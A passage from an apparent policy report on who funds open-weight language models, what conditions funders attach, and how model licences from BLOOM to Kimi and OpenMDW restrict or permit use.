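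Other donors have mostly paid Ai2 for specific projects. The Gates Foundation's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a two-year, $1.76 million grant for a benchmark of AI mathematics tutors. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of its weather models into an open tool for projecting climate change. Neither gift pays for a general language model.

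### The NSF and Nvidia project

Ai2's clearest funding commitment for large open models comes from a public award. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, and Nvidia promised $152 million for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), with $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2 leads the work, with research teams at the universities of Washington, New Hampshire and New Mexico and the University of Hawaii at Hilo. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Researcher Joins $152M Project to Advance AI for Scientific Research* puts its share at a little over $500,000, partly to manage a community of scientists who will try the models and report back.

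The award runs from August 2025 to July 2030. NSF's *Research Infrastructure*, the award record, shows $18.1 million of the agency's $75 million as obligated, or formally set aside for Ai2, so the NSF is paying in instalments. Part of Nvidia's $77 million contribution consists of its own software and servers built around its B300 chips. The cash share is not public, and the goods presumably cost Nvidia less to make than the value it puts on them. The full $77 million equals about three hours of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026.

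In return, Ai2 is to build a series of fully open models that work with text, images and other data, train them on scientific literature, and document them well enough for scientists to adapt them. The first applications are developing new materials, predicting what proteins do, and studying the weaknesses of language models. The project also trains early-career researchers. The NSF said it funded the work because universities could no longer afford to build powerful models and because the White House, in its AI Action Plan, wanted the United States to produce the leading open models.

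Ai2 switched on the project's computing cluster outside Austin, Texas, in May 2026, GeekWire reported. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) credits the project with several results, including Molmo 2, which can follow objects through a video, and OLMo Hybrid, a language model that in some cases needs about half as much training data. Both appeared before the cluster was running, so Ai2 must have trained them on other machines. The cluster's effect should be easier to judge from the models of 2027.

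Spread evenly over five years, OMAI's $152 million comes to about $30 million a year. That is more than ten times EleutherAI's budget and about a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. It is also about 3 percent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, and Lambert sees the price of a relevant model moving towards that scale.

A year of OMAI's funding, $30 million, is still one and a half times Arcee's budget for Trinity Large, but Ai2 cannot spend it all on one training run. Ai2 estimates that experiments before the final model take up 82 percent of a training effort in some cases. If that held for OMAI, and every dollar went on computing, about $5.5 million a year would remain for final runs, almost the same as DeepSeek reported in 2024 for the last stage of V3. The amount left for final runs would be lower, because the project also pays for staff, universities and training programmes. Ai2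 argues that publishing the experiments makes them more valuable, since other laboratories need not repeat them, but this does not let Ai2 train a larger model itself.

### State-backed models in Europe

Biderman asked the Senate forum for more public computing and pointed to governments that already provided it. Of the five largest publicly released language models at the time, she said, only the smallest came from the United States. The others came from the United Arab Emirates, China, Russia and France, where an international group had trained BLOOM on a public supercomputer. No American university had trained a model with 20 billion parameters or more.

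Switzerland's Apertus came out in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and published the training methods and data recipe along with the weights. Funding came through the Swiss AI Initiative, which the two universities launched in December 2023. The initiative started with 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes, and more than 10 million hours of chip time on Alps, the centre's supercomputer. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that computing time would be worth at least $20 million. The initiative also supports many other projects, so these sums don't show what Apertus itself cost.

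The universities present the model as a public good that anyone can inspect and that Swiss researchers, companies and public bodies can build on without depending on a foreign supplier. They trained it on more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which has too few speakers to interest most companies. They could do this on a modest cash budget because the Swiss government had already bought the Alps supercomputer for science in general. A university without access to such a machine would have to raise the money to rent the same chips.

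The European Union's OpenEuroLLM project has a budget of €37.4 million over three years from February 2025, of which the EU's Digital Europe Programme supplies €20.6 million. Charles University in Prague coordinates about 20 universities, companies and supercomputing centres, which are to produce a family of open models for all the official EU languages. The stated aim is to give European businesses and public services models that respect European rules, and to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese technology.

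The project's annual budget is about €12.5 million, less than half of OMAI's. An even split among the 20 partner organisations would give each around €620,000 a year, enough for a small research team. Mistral's funding round of September 2025 was about 45 times as large as the project's total budget. The partners also get computing time on Europe's public supercomputers, which may be worth more than the cash for a project like this. But they have to agree on data, design and division of labour, which a company such as Mistral can decide internally.

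France has also tried to combine public and private money. In February 2025 it launched a $400 million foundation for public-interest AI with backing from technology companies and philanthropies, according to Fortune (2025). Eight other countries, including Germany, Kenya and Chile, supported it at launch, and the Omidyar Network's AI Collaborative was one of the main philanthropic funders. The sum is more than two and a half times OMAI's, but building models is only one of its possible uses.

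### The United Arab Emirates

The government of Abu Dhabi pays for Falcon through the Technology Innovation Institute, the research arm of its Advanced Technology Research Council. Training Falcon 180B, which the institute released under its own licence in September 2023, took about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $14 million, excluding salaries and experiments. In February 2024 the council announced a Falcon Foundation to promote open generative AI and pledged $300 million to it, about twice the value of OMAI. Officials wanted the country to develop its own advanced technology and to be known for sharing it.

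The institute's later models were smaller. The biggest Falcon 3 model, from December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the biggest in the Falcon-H1 family of 2025 had 34 billion. Small models are cheaper to run and suit phones and local servers, so there was a good technical case for them. Still, a wealthy state had spent a great deal on one of the largest open models in the world and then stopped competing at that size, much as EleutherAI had done with almost no money.

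A second Emirati developer of large models, the Institute of Foundation Models, released K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026. The institute is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. (Its K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.) WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), a report by the state news agency, describes six models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and can run on a watch. The largest has 375 billion, of which it uses 23 billion at a time, and the institute designed it to compete with leading open-weight models. The university calls K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in the history of AI.

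Eric Xing, the institute's founder, wanted to show regulators and public-interest groups that a model can be both open and competitive, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Reuters also links the launch to the UAE's effort to become a global centre for AI. The announcement in Al Bayan's *جامعة محمد بن زايد تطلق مجموعة «K2 Horizon» للذكاء الاصطناعي* calls the UAE a country that decided to build AI instead of waiting for it to arrive. These statements show why the country wants such models, but not that officials influenced what the institute tested or which models it released. Still, a developer inside a state university would find it hard to refuse officials.

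WAM's report gives no cost for K2 Horizon, so the project can't be compared financially with OMAI or OpenEuroLLM. The day after the launch, Cornelißen's *K2 Horizon* (2026) found the licence in order but the promised training data still missing.

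## What funders ask for in return

Funders rarely restrict how people may use the open models they pay for. Their published conditions mostly apply to the developer, covering what kind of organisation it is, what it works on, what it publishes and how it uses borrowed computing power. The European Union requires much of the research it funds to serve civil purposes, but that rule covers the funded project, not the people who download the result. One EU contest did ask its winners for a licence that would bar users from commercial use, whether or not that use was harmful.

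Start-ups seldom publish their agreements with investors, and foundations seldom publish theirs with the groups they support, so some of these agreements may contain restrictions that outsiders do not know about. But any restriction on users would have to appear in the model's licence, which anyone can read.

### The recipient's legal form

In the best-documented case of a funder asking a developer to change its legal form, EleutherAI refused. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that one of Silicon Valley's most prominent venture capitalists promised to raise $100 million, over 30 times the laboratory's annual budget, if it gave up its status as a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt American charity. A charity has no shares to sell, so investors cannot own part of it or take a share of its profits. The article does not name the investor or mention any condition on how people could use the models. If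 EleutherAI had accepted, its new shareholders would probably have had a say in whether later models stayed open.

Charitable donors want the opposite assurance. Large foundations often ask Biderman, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk. In 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit, because it wanted more money than donors would give. It then released GPT-3 without the code. By then, the donors had already given their money. The Omidyar Network, one of EleutherAI's funders, later helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's plan to become for-profit.

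The EU has used eligibility rules to favour European business in two contests for time on public supercomputers to train large models. The first, the Large AI Grand Challenge, was open only to small and medium-sized companies in the EU applying alone, according to *“Large AI Grand Challenge” Apply now!*, a notice from Cineca, the Italian computing centre that hosts one of the machines. The second, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge of February 2026, required applicants to be under EU control and a private-sector company to lead each team, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). Charles University, which coordinates OpenEuroLLM, could therefore have joined a team but not led one.

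### Topics, publication and reports

Public funders more often set the subject of the work. The NSF and Nvidia are paying Ai2 for fully open models that serve American scientists, and the NSF's announcement does not mention any forbidden uses. That is weak evidence that there are none, because the binding terms are in the award documents and the NSF's general grant conditions, which a press release would not normally repeat. In the announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, says he wants American open models to set the standard for business and research worldwide. A list of banned uses would make that a little harder, so the government might not want one.

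Foundations' public records don't show the full terms of their grants either. The Gates Foundation's entry for its grant to Ai2 gives the amount, duration and purpose, but not the full grant agreement. The Chronicle describes the concerns of EleutherAI's foundation donors, but not the terms they set. There is no evidence that these foundations restrict how people use the models, but the sources are too incomplete to rule it out.

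Google publishes its conditions for lending processors to researchers through the TPU Research Cloud, which supported EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J. The processors are free, though participants pay for storage and some smaller machines. In return, the programme's *FAQ* asks participants to share their results through papers, code, blog posts or other means, which gives Google publicity, and to send Google detailed feedback on the hardware. They must also accept Google's terms and conduct their research in accordance with its AI Principles, a statement of how Google thinks people should develop AI. This last requirement is close to an ethics clause, but it applies to the researchers only while they do their research. The *FAQ* lists no conditions on the licence of a model they release or on what its users may do.

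EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, national governments and companies, buys and runs Europe's public supercomputers and makes similar requests of their users. According to EuroHPC JU, users of its AI Factories, the sites equipped for training AI models, generally promise to acknowledge the computer in their publications, contribute to events that publicise the work, and submit a final report. That report describes what the developer did with its computing time, so it can contain little information about what other people will do with the model.

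A duty to publish results does not always include a duty to release model weights. The standard grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires recipients to make their results public as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property, security rules and other legitimate interests. The European Commission (2026) defines this as public disclosure "by appropriate means", including scientific publications, so a laboratory could publish a paper and keep the model private. Recipients must also use their best efforts for up to four years after the project to exploit the results or get someone else to. If nobody has done so within a year of the project's end, they must use a public website to look for someone who will.

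EuroHPC's founding regulation of 2021 (on EUR-Lex) requires an "open science approach" from users but exempts small and medium-sized companies doing their own private innovation. These companies could also get computing time free, so a start-up could train a model at public expense and sell access to it. This may well have been deliberate, since the EU wanted to help small companies compete.

The EU has since asked for more from developers who want to train the largest models. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered one winner up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's total computing resources for a year. In exchange, the winner must build a model with at least 400 billion parameters, comply with the EU's AI Act, and make the model's weights and architecture open. The European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA and says the consortium's model will be openly available. *Council Regulation (EU)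 2026/150*, which amended EuroHPC's rules in January 2026, also allows free computing for European projects that develop open frontier models. It requires the developers to make those models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe.

### The civil-use rule

The EU's standard Horizon Europe agreement requires recipients to ensure that their funded activities have "an exclusive focus on civil applications", unless the call for proposals provides otherwise. This rule is in the agreement's ethics terms, which also ban work aimed at human cloning, heritable genetic changes and the creation of embryos for research, but none of these specific bans concerns AI. Projects that raise ethical issues need approval, for example from an ethics committee, before the relevant work starts. Recipients also accept accountability for the "wider impacts" of their research,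 but the ethics terms do not specify what that would mean for someone who publishes a model.

The wording for the supercomputers was looser. The 2021 regulation required that their use "focus on civilian applications" and allowed direct access for projects that the EU considered essential to its security and defence. The Large AI Grand Challenge, which ran on the same machines with Horizon Europe money, returned to the stricter rule and accepted only projects with an exclusively civil purpose.

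A civil-use rule is easier to apply to a drone than to a language model. A general-purpose model can summarise documents for a hospital or an army without being changed. The funder can check what the developer planned to build, who its partners were and how it used the computing time, but it cannot tell from the finished weights whether the model is civil. A developer can therefore follow the rule in good faith and still produce a model that is useful to an army.

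The EU is also relaxing the rule. In December 2025 governments approved an exception for the EIC Accelerator, a part of Horizon Europe that supports young companies, and it took effect in June 2026, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence technologies*. The European Innovation Council, which runs the Accelerator, also launched a €100 million fund for defence start-ups. Companies can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million for technology with civil and military uses, including AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*. The new EuroHPC regulation adds "security-use" to the needs that its systems should serve, and lets EuroHPC's board set special access rules for security projects at the biggest new sites.

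### Investors' votes and vetoes

Investors can influence a company for as long as they hold shares, while donors lose their main leverage when the grant ends. A venture investor often negotiates a board seat or the right to block certain decisions, such as a sale of the company. In principle, it could also ask for a veto over the release of model weights. Published sources do not show whether any investor in the start-ups that train open models has done this, and these companies' shareholder agreements are mostly private. At Meta, other shareholders have little chance of blocking a release, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can overrule them.

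At least one philanthropic funder has bought shares to influence a developer's behavior. In 2024 the Omidyar Network took a stake in Anthropic, whose models are closed, with the explicit goal of maintaining ethical commitments, according to the Chronicle. The article does not mention a board seat or a veto. Without such rights, a small shareholder in a company worth many billions has little influence beyond making requests.

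The EU has given itself a veto over some decisions about AI gigafactories, the very large computing sites it plans to build with companies. It will cover up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more national governments must at least match that. In return, a body of public representatives must approve in advance any change of ownership or control that affects EU interests, any relocation of critical assets outside the EU, any significant change in the site's strategic purpose, and any access agreement with an organisation from another country that raises concerns. A funder with a minority share can evidently get binding rights if it asks for them at the start. The listed rights cover the site and its customers, but they do not include a vote on releasing models trained there.

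### Why grant terms do not reach users

A grant agreement is a contract, so it generally binds only the parties that entered into it. Suppose a start-up uses a Horizon Europe grant to train a language model for hospitals and publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. An arms manufacturer downloads the model and fine-tunes it to help select targets. The start-up has kept its promise to the Commission, because the grant paid for civil work, and the manufacturer never made any promise. Even if the start-up had broken its terms, the Commission could only demand money back from the start-up. The manufacturer's only legal connection to either of them is the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not forbid military use.

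To reach the manufacturer, the funder would need a flow-down clause, which obliges a recipient to impose the same condition on whoever receives the thing next. Horizon Europe's agreement has such a clause for transfers of ownership. A recipient that transfers its results must pass on its obligations regarding them, and the new owner must do the same in any later transfer. Recipients may also license their results if they can still meet their own obligations, but the licensing terms do not require them to pass any obligations on to the licensee. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a licence, not ownership, so the flow-down clause does not apply. Even if it did, it might not help much, because the civil-use rule concerns the funded activities, not the results.

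In some calls the Commission can also object, for up to four years after the project, if a recipient wants to transfer its results, or license them exclusively, to an organisation in a country outside the programme. A standard open-weight licence gives everyone the same rights, so it is not exclusive and the Commission cannot object on this ground. The equivalent clause for Euratom, the EU's nuclear research programme, also covers non-exclusive licences, so the difference is presumably deliberate.

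A stricter clause could prevent an open release. If a call limits participation to protect the EU's security or strategic interests, recipients need prior approval to license their results to anyone established in an ineligible country. Anyone in the world can accept an open-weight licence, so the developer would have to ask the Commission first or keep the weights private. The clause gives the Commission control over who gets the model only until the weights are public.

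The Large AI Grand Challenge is an example of a condition that could reach users. The winners were to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters within a year. They then had to release it under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, from the EU's research information service. A winner that released its model this way would be writing the funder's condition into the licence, and everyone who accepted the licence would have to follow it. (By the usual definition a licence that forbids business use is not open source at all.)

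Winners could meet the condition by publishing their findings, and could then do what they liked with the model. LUMI, the Finnish-based supercomputer centre that supplied part of the computing, used softer wording, saying only that winners "are expected to" meet the condition. Four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million hours of chip time. At the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that time would be worth about $16 million. With 94 proposals for four prizes, the organisers could probably have insisted on a stricter licence and a ban on harmful uses. BLOOM's licence contains such a ban, but the researchers behind the model wrote it, not the French state, which lent them a supercomputer.

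| Condition | Who is bound | Does it survive release? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form, such as remaining a non-profit | The developer | Not for users; the developer may have to keep its status |
| Topic of the work | The developer, during the project | No |
| Duty to publish | The developer | No; publishing fulfils it |
| Civil use of a grant or a public supercomputer | The developer and its partners, during the project | No |
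| Reports to the funder | The developer | Only until the final report |
| Approval before licensing to ineligible countries | The developer | No, but it can prevent the release |
| Non-commercial licence | The developer, then everyone who accepts the licence | Yes, as far as someone enforces the licence |
| Investor's vote or veto | The company | For later models, but not for copies already downloaded |

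### Governments as suppliers and customers

A government can affect open models without paying for them, by controlling the hardware. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. The requirement depends on who uses the computing power, whether they are building a medical model or a hacking tool. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. The rule may delay the next Kimi model, but it does not affect copies of K3.1 Pro.

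A government that buys AI can also press a developer to drop restrictions. In early 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models with fewer limits. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Lambert and Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, discussed the designation as the news broke, and both strongly opposed it.

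Ball described a government threat that went well beyond cancelling a contract. Taken literally, it would have barred every military contractor from any commercial relations with Anthropic. Nvidia could not have sold it chips, Amazon could not have sold it cloud services, and neither could have remained an investor. Ball said the government does not have this power, but he thought the episode would make companies wary of relying on any supplier the government could pressure. Developers of open models also depend on chip makers and cloud companies, so a government could threaten them in the same way.

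The department had to negotiate with Anthropic because the company controls its models and could refuse to supply them on other terms. It would have less reason to negotiate over an open-weight model with a permissive licence, because it could download the model and use it for anything the law allows. Lambert mentioned that some people worry about this. A licence that banned autonomous weapons would give the developer grounds for a complaint but little other recourse.

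Ball nevertheless expects the dispute to help open models in the long run. He said foreign governments already fear that an American president might turn off public services that run on American closed models, and that they now have more reason to fear it. He called open weights an "insurance policy" for people who want access to AI that no government can take away. He was much less confident that anyone would pay for such models, and expected closed American laboratories to pull further ahead over the next five years.

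### Whether several funders protect independence

Lambert, then at Ai2, told Ball that building another institute like it, with a budget of around $100 million, would mostly require befriending a billionaire. A developer that relies on one patron cannot easily say no to them, but with several funders it can lose one and carry on. EleutherAI could turn down $100 million partly because it already had several backers, although its small budget also helped. Ball suggested that sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds could share the cost of much larger models. He was uneasy about the idea because he thought a global consortium would probably be bad for the world, and Lambert expected it to build worse AI.

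The sceptical view is that any funder steers a developer by choosing what to pay for, and that adding more funders does not change this. Biderman wants people who understand AI and have no financial interest in its success. Her donors have made that possible, but they also have their own ideas about what such people should do. Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, told the Chronicle that AI needs "seat belts and catalytic converters", such as tools for detecting faked images and auditing models, and that building data centres had never been philanthropy's role. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, looks for projects with a public benefit and no immediate commercial value, and has paid for AI studies of historical paintings. The Allen estate's fund has reportedly moved towards practical applications too. Each choice is easy to defend,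 but together they leave almost nobody to pay for a large general-purpose model, and another foundation with similar priorities would not help.

Funders may also share interests that a count of them would miss. The Omidyar Network supports EleutherAI and owns part of Anthropic, a closed developer. There is no sign that it has used one position to help the other, and it may fund EleutherAI simply because it wants to support several kinds of AI research. But Arcee lost potential investors because of conflicts of this kind, so such conflicts can determine whether a model gets funded at all.

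The two views concern different decisions. Having several funders helps a developer resist a demand about a project already under way, but it does not ensure that anyone will pay for the next one. Near the frontier, funding the next project looks like the more serious problem. There are few recorded cases of a funder trying to dictate terms to an open developer, and in the clearest one the developer refused. There are many more cases of developers failing to find the money for a larger model.

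Competition between funders also makes use restrictions harder to impose. A developer that dislikes a foundation's ban on military use can look for a backer with less reason to impose one, such as Nvidia. The foundation would have to offer enough money to make the ban worth accepting.

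## Use restrictions in model licences

The researchers behind BLOOM banned harmful uses in its 2022 licence, and Meta, Google and DeepSeek later published bans of their own. Google and DeepSeek have since moved to standard licences without such bans. Several of the strongest open-weight models now have licences that allow almost any use but require large companies to pay to resell the model.

### How BLOOM's licence works

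BLOOM has a responsible AI licence (RAIL), a type of licence that allows reuse but forbids listed harmful uses and requires the same bans on modified versions. BigScience (2022), the international research project that built the model, gives everyone a free, worldwide and perpetual right to copy and distribute BLOOM and its derivatives, subject to the licence's terms. Recipients may also fine-tune the model and run it as a service for others.

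An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses. Some, such as exploiting minors, are crimes almost everywhere, but others are lawful in many countries, such as publishing machine-written text without saying so, interpreting medical results, or predicting from people's writing whether they will commit fraud. The list does not mention weapons, warfare or hacking, so the licence forbids them mainly where the law already does. If the start-up that trained a model for hospitals had built it on BLOOM, the hospitals could not have used it to give medical advice. An arms manufacturer that lawfully used it to select targets might have complied with the licence, unless this counted as harming people because of their behaviour or personal characteristics, which the list also forbids.

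The flow-down clause extends the bans to later users. A company that modifies BLOOM may add its own terms, but it must include the bans as an enforceable provision, pass on a copy of the licence, and require its own users to comply. The same duties apply to a company that only offers access through an API. BigScience's definition of a derivative also covers a new model trained on BLOOM's outputs to perform similarly, even though it contains none of BLOOM's weights.

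Unlike many licences, BLOOM's has no clause that ends a user's rights after a forbidden use. It calls the copyright grant "irrevocable", and a user loses only the patent licence, and only for bringing a patent suit over the model. BigScience could argue that the grant was always subject to the bans, so a user who ignores them never had permission. The user could answer that nobody can withdraw an irrevocable right. BigScience also reserved a right to restrict forbidden use remotely, but this would be hard to enforce when the model runs on someone else's computer.

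Later licences were clearer about the consequences of breach. BigCode, a project that trains models to write code, made compliance with its bans "a condition to the grants". Nvidia's Open Model License of 2025 automatically ended a user's rights if the user disabled a model's safety guardrails without a suitable replacement. Courts might still not enforce these terms.

As far as the record shows, BLOOM's use restrictions came from the project itself. The preamble to BigScience's licence links them to the project's Ethical Charter and to its documentation of the model's limits. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, project member yjernite wrote that the licence grew out of several conversations among participants about combining openness with responsibility. The RAIL Initiative, a group that promotes such licences, says in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* that it helped draft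 this one. None of these accounts mentions a request for restrictions from the French state, which lent the project the supercomputer.

### Who may earn money from the model

Model licences can include ethical bans, which forbid uses that could hurt someone, and commercial terms, which settle who pays, who gets credit and where the developer offers the model. Llama 4, from April 2025, has both. Anyone who uses it agrees to Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which bans military uses among others. The Llama 3.2 licence makes such a policy binding by listing compliance among the conditions of use, alongside a requirement that a derived model's name start with "Llama".

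Other Llama 4 terms protect Meta's business and apply whether or not a use causes harm. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission from Meta to use it. The policy also withholds rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union, although they may use products that contain these models.

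Meta's newer models have other licences, and Meta restricts the stronger models more. On 10 August 2026, Hugging Face (2026) announced the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that Meta requires a commercial agreement from any company group with over $20 million in annual revenue that wants to sell access to the much larger Muse Spark Open. Meta keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

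Moonshot tightened its terms in a similar way. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), added one sentence to the MIT licence, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". In July 2026 Moonshot released K3 under its own licence, which also requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months.

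The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains that the definition of such a business covers companies whose customers get meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. It excludes finished products with the model inside and services that only relay requests to other hosts. A bank that runs K3 for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing. A programming tool like Cursor would probably fall outside the definition, although the duty to display Kimi's name could still apply.

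The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi. According to 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, a start-up that makes $19 million entirely from selling access to models does not need an agreement, but a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs one before its first sale. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, call the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. SiliconFlow, which 虎嗅网 describes as China's largest independent seller of model access, would fall below it, with revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025.

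Moonshot asks its partners for up to 30 percent of the revenue, according to one of two unnamed people familiar with the terms cited in The Indian Express' *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model*. Moonshot kept both the agreement and the naming duty for its newest release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. These reports describe no list of forbidden harmful uses. Moonshot instead tried to limit hacking by removing data from the model's training.

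Alibaba charges for its flagship and usually gives away smaller models. Its Qwen3.8-27B has an Apache 2.0 licence, while large businesses that sell services based on Qwen3.8-Max need an agreement. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' licences do not refer to it. In September 2026 Alibaba dropped Apache 2.0 for a new image model, Qwen-Image-2.1, although the visual part of that model has only 7 billion parameters. Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, described it as a strong model that readers were not free to deploy.

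DeepSeek once attached a list of use restrictions to its main models, but it released V4 Pro under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. Google made a similar change with Gemma 4 in April 2026. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 in August 2025 and asked users, in a short separate policy, to obey the law.

Falcon's licences are harder to classify. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute first asked commercial users of Falcon 40B for a royalty, then changed the licence to Apache 2.0 within weeks. For Falcon 2 and Falcon 3 it used its own adaptation of Apache 2.0, which gives users broad permission but includes an acceptable use policy that bans certain uses.

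| Release | Licence | Bans on harmful uses | Commercial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | RAIL | 13 listed uses | None |
| Llama 4 (2025) | Meta's own | Yes, in a policy that the licence makes binding | User threshold, naming duty, EU exclusion for multimodal models |
| Muse Spark Open (2026) | Meta's own | None reported | Agreement for large sellers of model access |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | None |
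| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | Apache 2.0 | Only in a separate policy | None |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | Alibaba's own | None reported | Agreement for large sellers of services |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | MIT | None | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Moonshot's own | None reported | Agreement for large sellers of model access; naming duty |
| Falcon 3 (2024) | The institute's own, adapted from Apache 2.0 | Yes, in an attached policy | No revenue threshold |
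| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | OpenMDW-1.1 | None | None |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Apache 2.0 | Only in a separate policy | None |

### How common use policies are

Most popular models in the wider market come without a use policy. For *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) read the model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They recorded each model's licence and any acceptable use policy, and searched the cards for safety-related words using risk categories from the US standards agency NIST.

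Of the 500 models, 425 (85.0 percent) had an explicit licence, but only 106 (21.2 percent) had an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences covered 61.4 percent of the 500, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). Nearly all the models had a model card, and three quarters of the cards had a section on safety. But many of these sections contained only a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of how it was tested.

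The 21.2 percent figure depends on what counts as having a policy. Chae and colleagues left out Alibaba's usage policy because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the sample, so including them would have nearly doubled the share, to 40.4 percent. Leaving them out seems right, since users can hardly follow a policy they never see. The 21.2 percent also includes 17 Gemma models from before Google changed its licence. Without them, 17.8 percent of the sample had a use policy, always as part of a custom licence.

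Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The researchers counted governance-related words in each model's card and found that downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many such words and Qwen's developers using few. A word count is a crude measure, because a card can mention biological weapons many times and still report no test. The result still suggests that users do not choose models for their safety documentation, so developers have little commercial reason to improve it.

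These figures describe what people download, and many popular models are small or old. They are weak evidence about licences near the frontier, where the few developers have changed their terms several times since January.

### Why developers moved to permissive terms

When Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, it replaced its own licence with Apache 2.0. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* calls the earlier terms more restrictive. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) argues that developers need clear rights and should not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Corporate lawyers already know Apache 2.0 and can approve it quickly, but they have to read a custom licence line by line and guess what its bans cover. Google gave up little by loosening the terms, since the largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters and the company keeps its flagship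 Gemini models closed.

However, Apache 2.0 is a software licence, and a model release also includes weights, documentation and sometimes data. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, wrote the Open Model, Data and Weights licence (OpenMDW) to cover all of these and released the first version in 2025. It released version 1.1 on 28 May 2026 and announced that Nvidia would use it for future Nemotron models and three other families of open models (Linux Foundation, 2026). In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) counted 19 Nvidia models under the licence by August, along with Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 and six of Arcee's Trinity models.

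OpenMDW-1.1 fits on one page. It lets people use the material "without restriction" under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, provided they keep the licence and any notices when they pass it on. It also places no limits on the model's outputs, whereas some commercial providers forbid customers to train other models on their models' outputs. Users have to clear any rights others may hold in the material, such as copyright in the training data.

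The OpenMDW licence ends if the user sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, except in response to a similar suit. For example, a newspaper using Nvidia's Nemotron under this licence would lose the right to do so if it sued Nvidia for training the model on its articles. The equivalent clause in Apache 2.0 covers only patents. The penalty for suing under OpenMDW is clearer than the penalty for a forbidden use under BLOOM's licence.

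Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence in August. In the *For Approval* discussion on the Initiative's mailing list, participants disagreed about whether termination clauses in earlier licences were a precedent for this clause, since the earlier ones concerned patents. Open Source For You reported that the Initiative had not yet decided.

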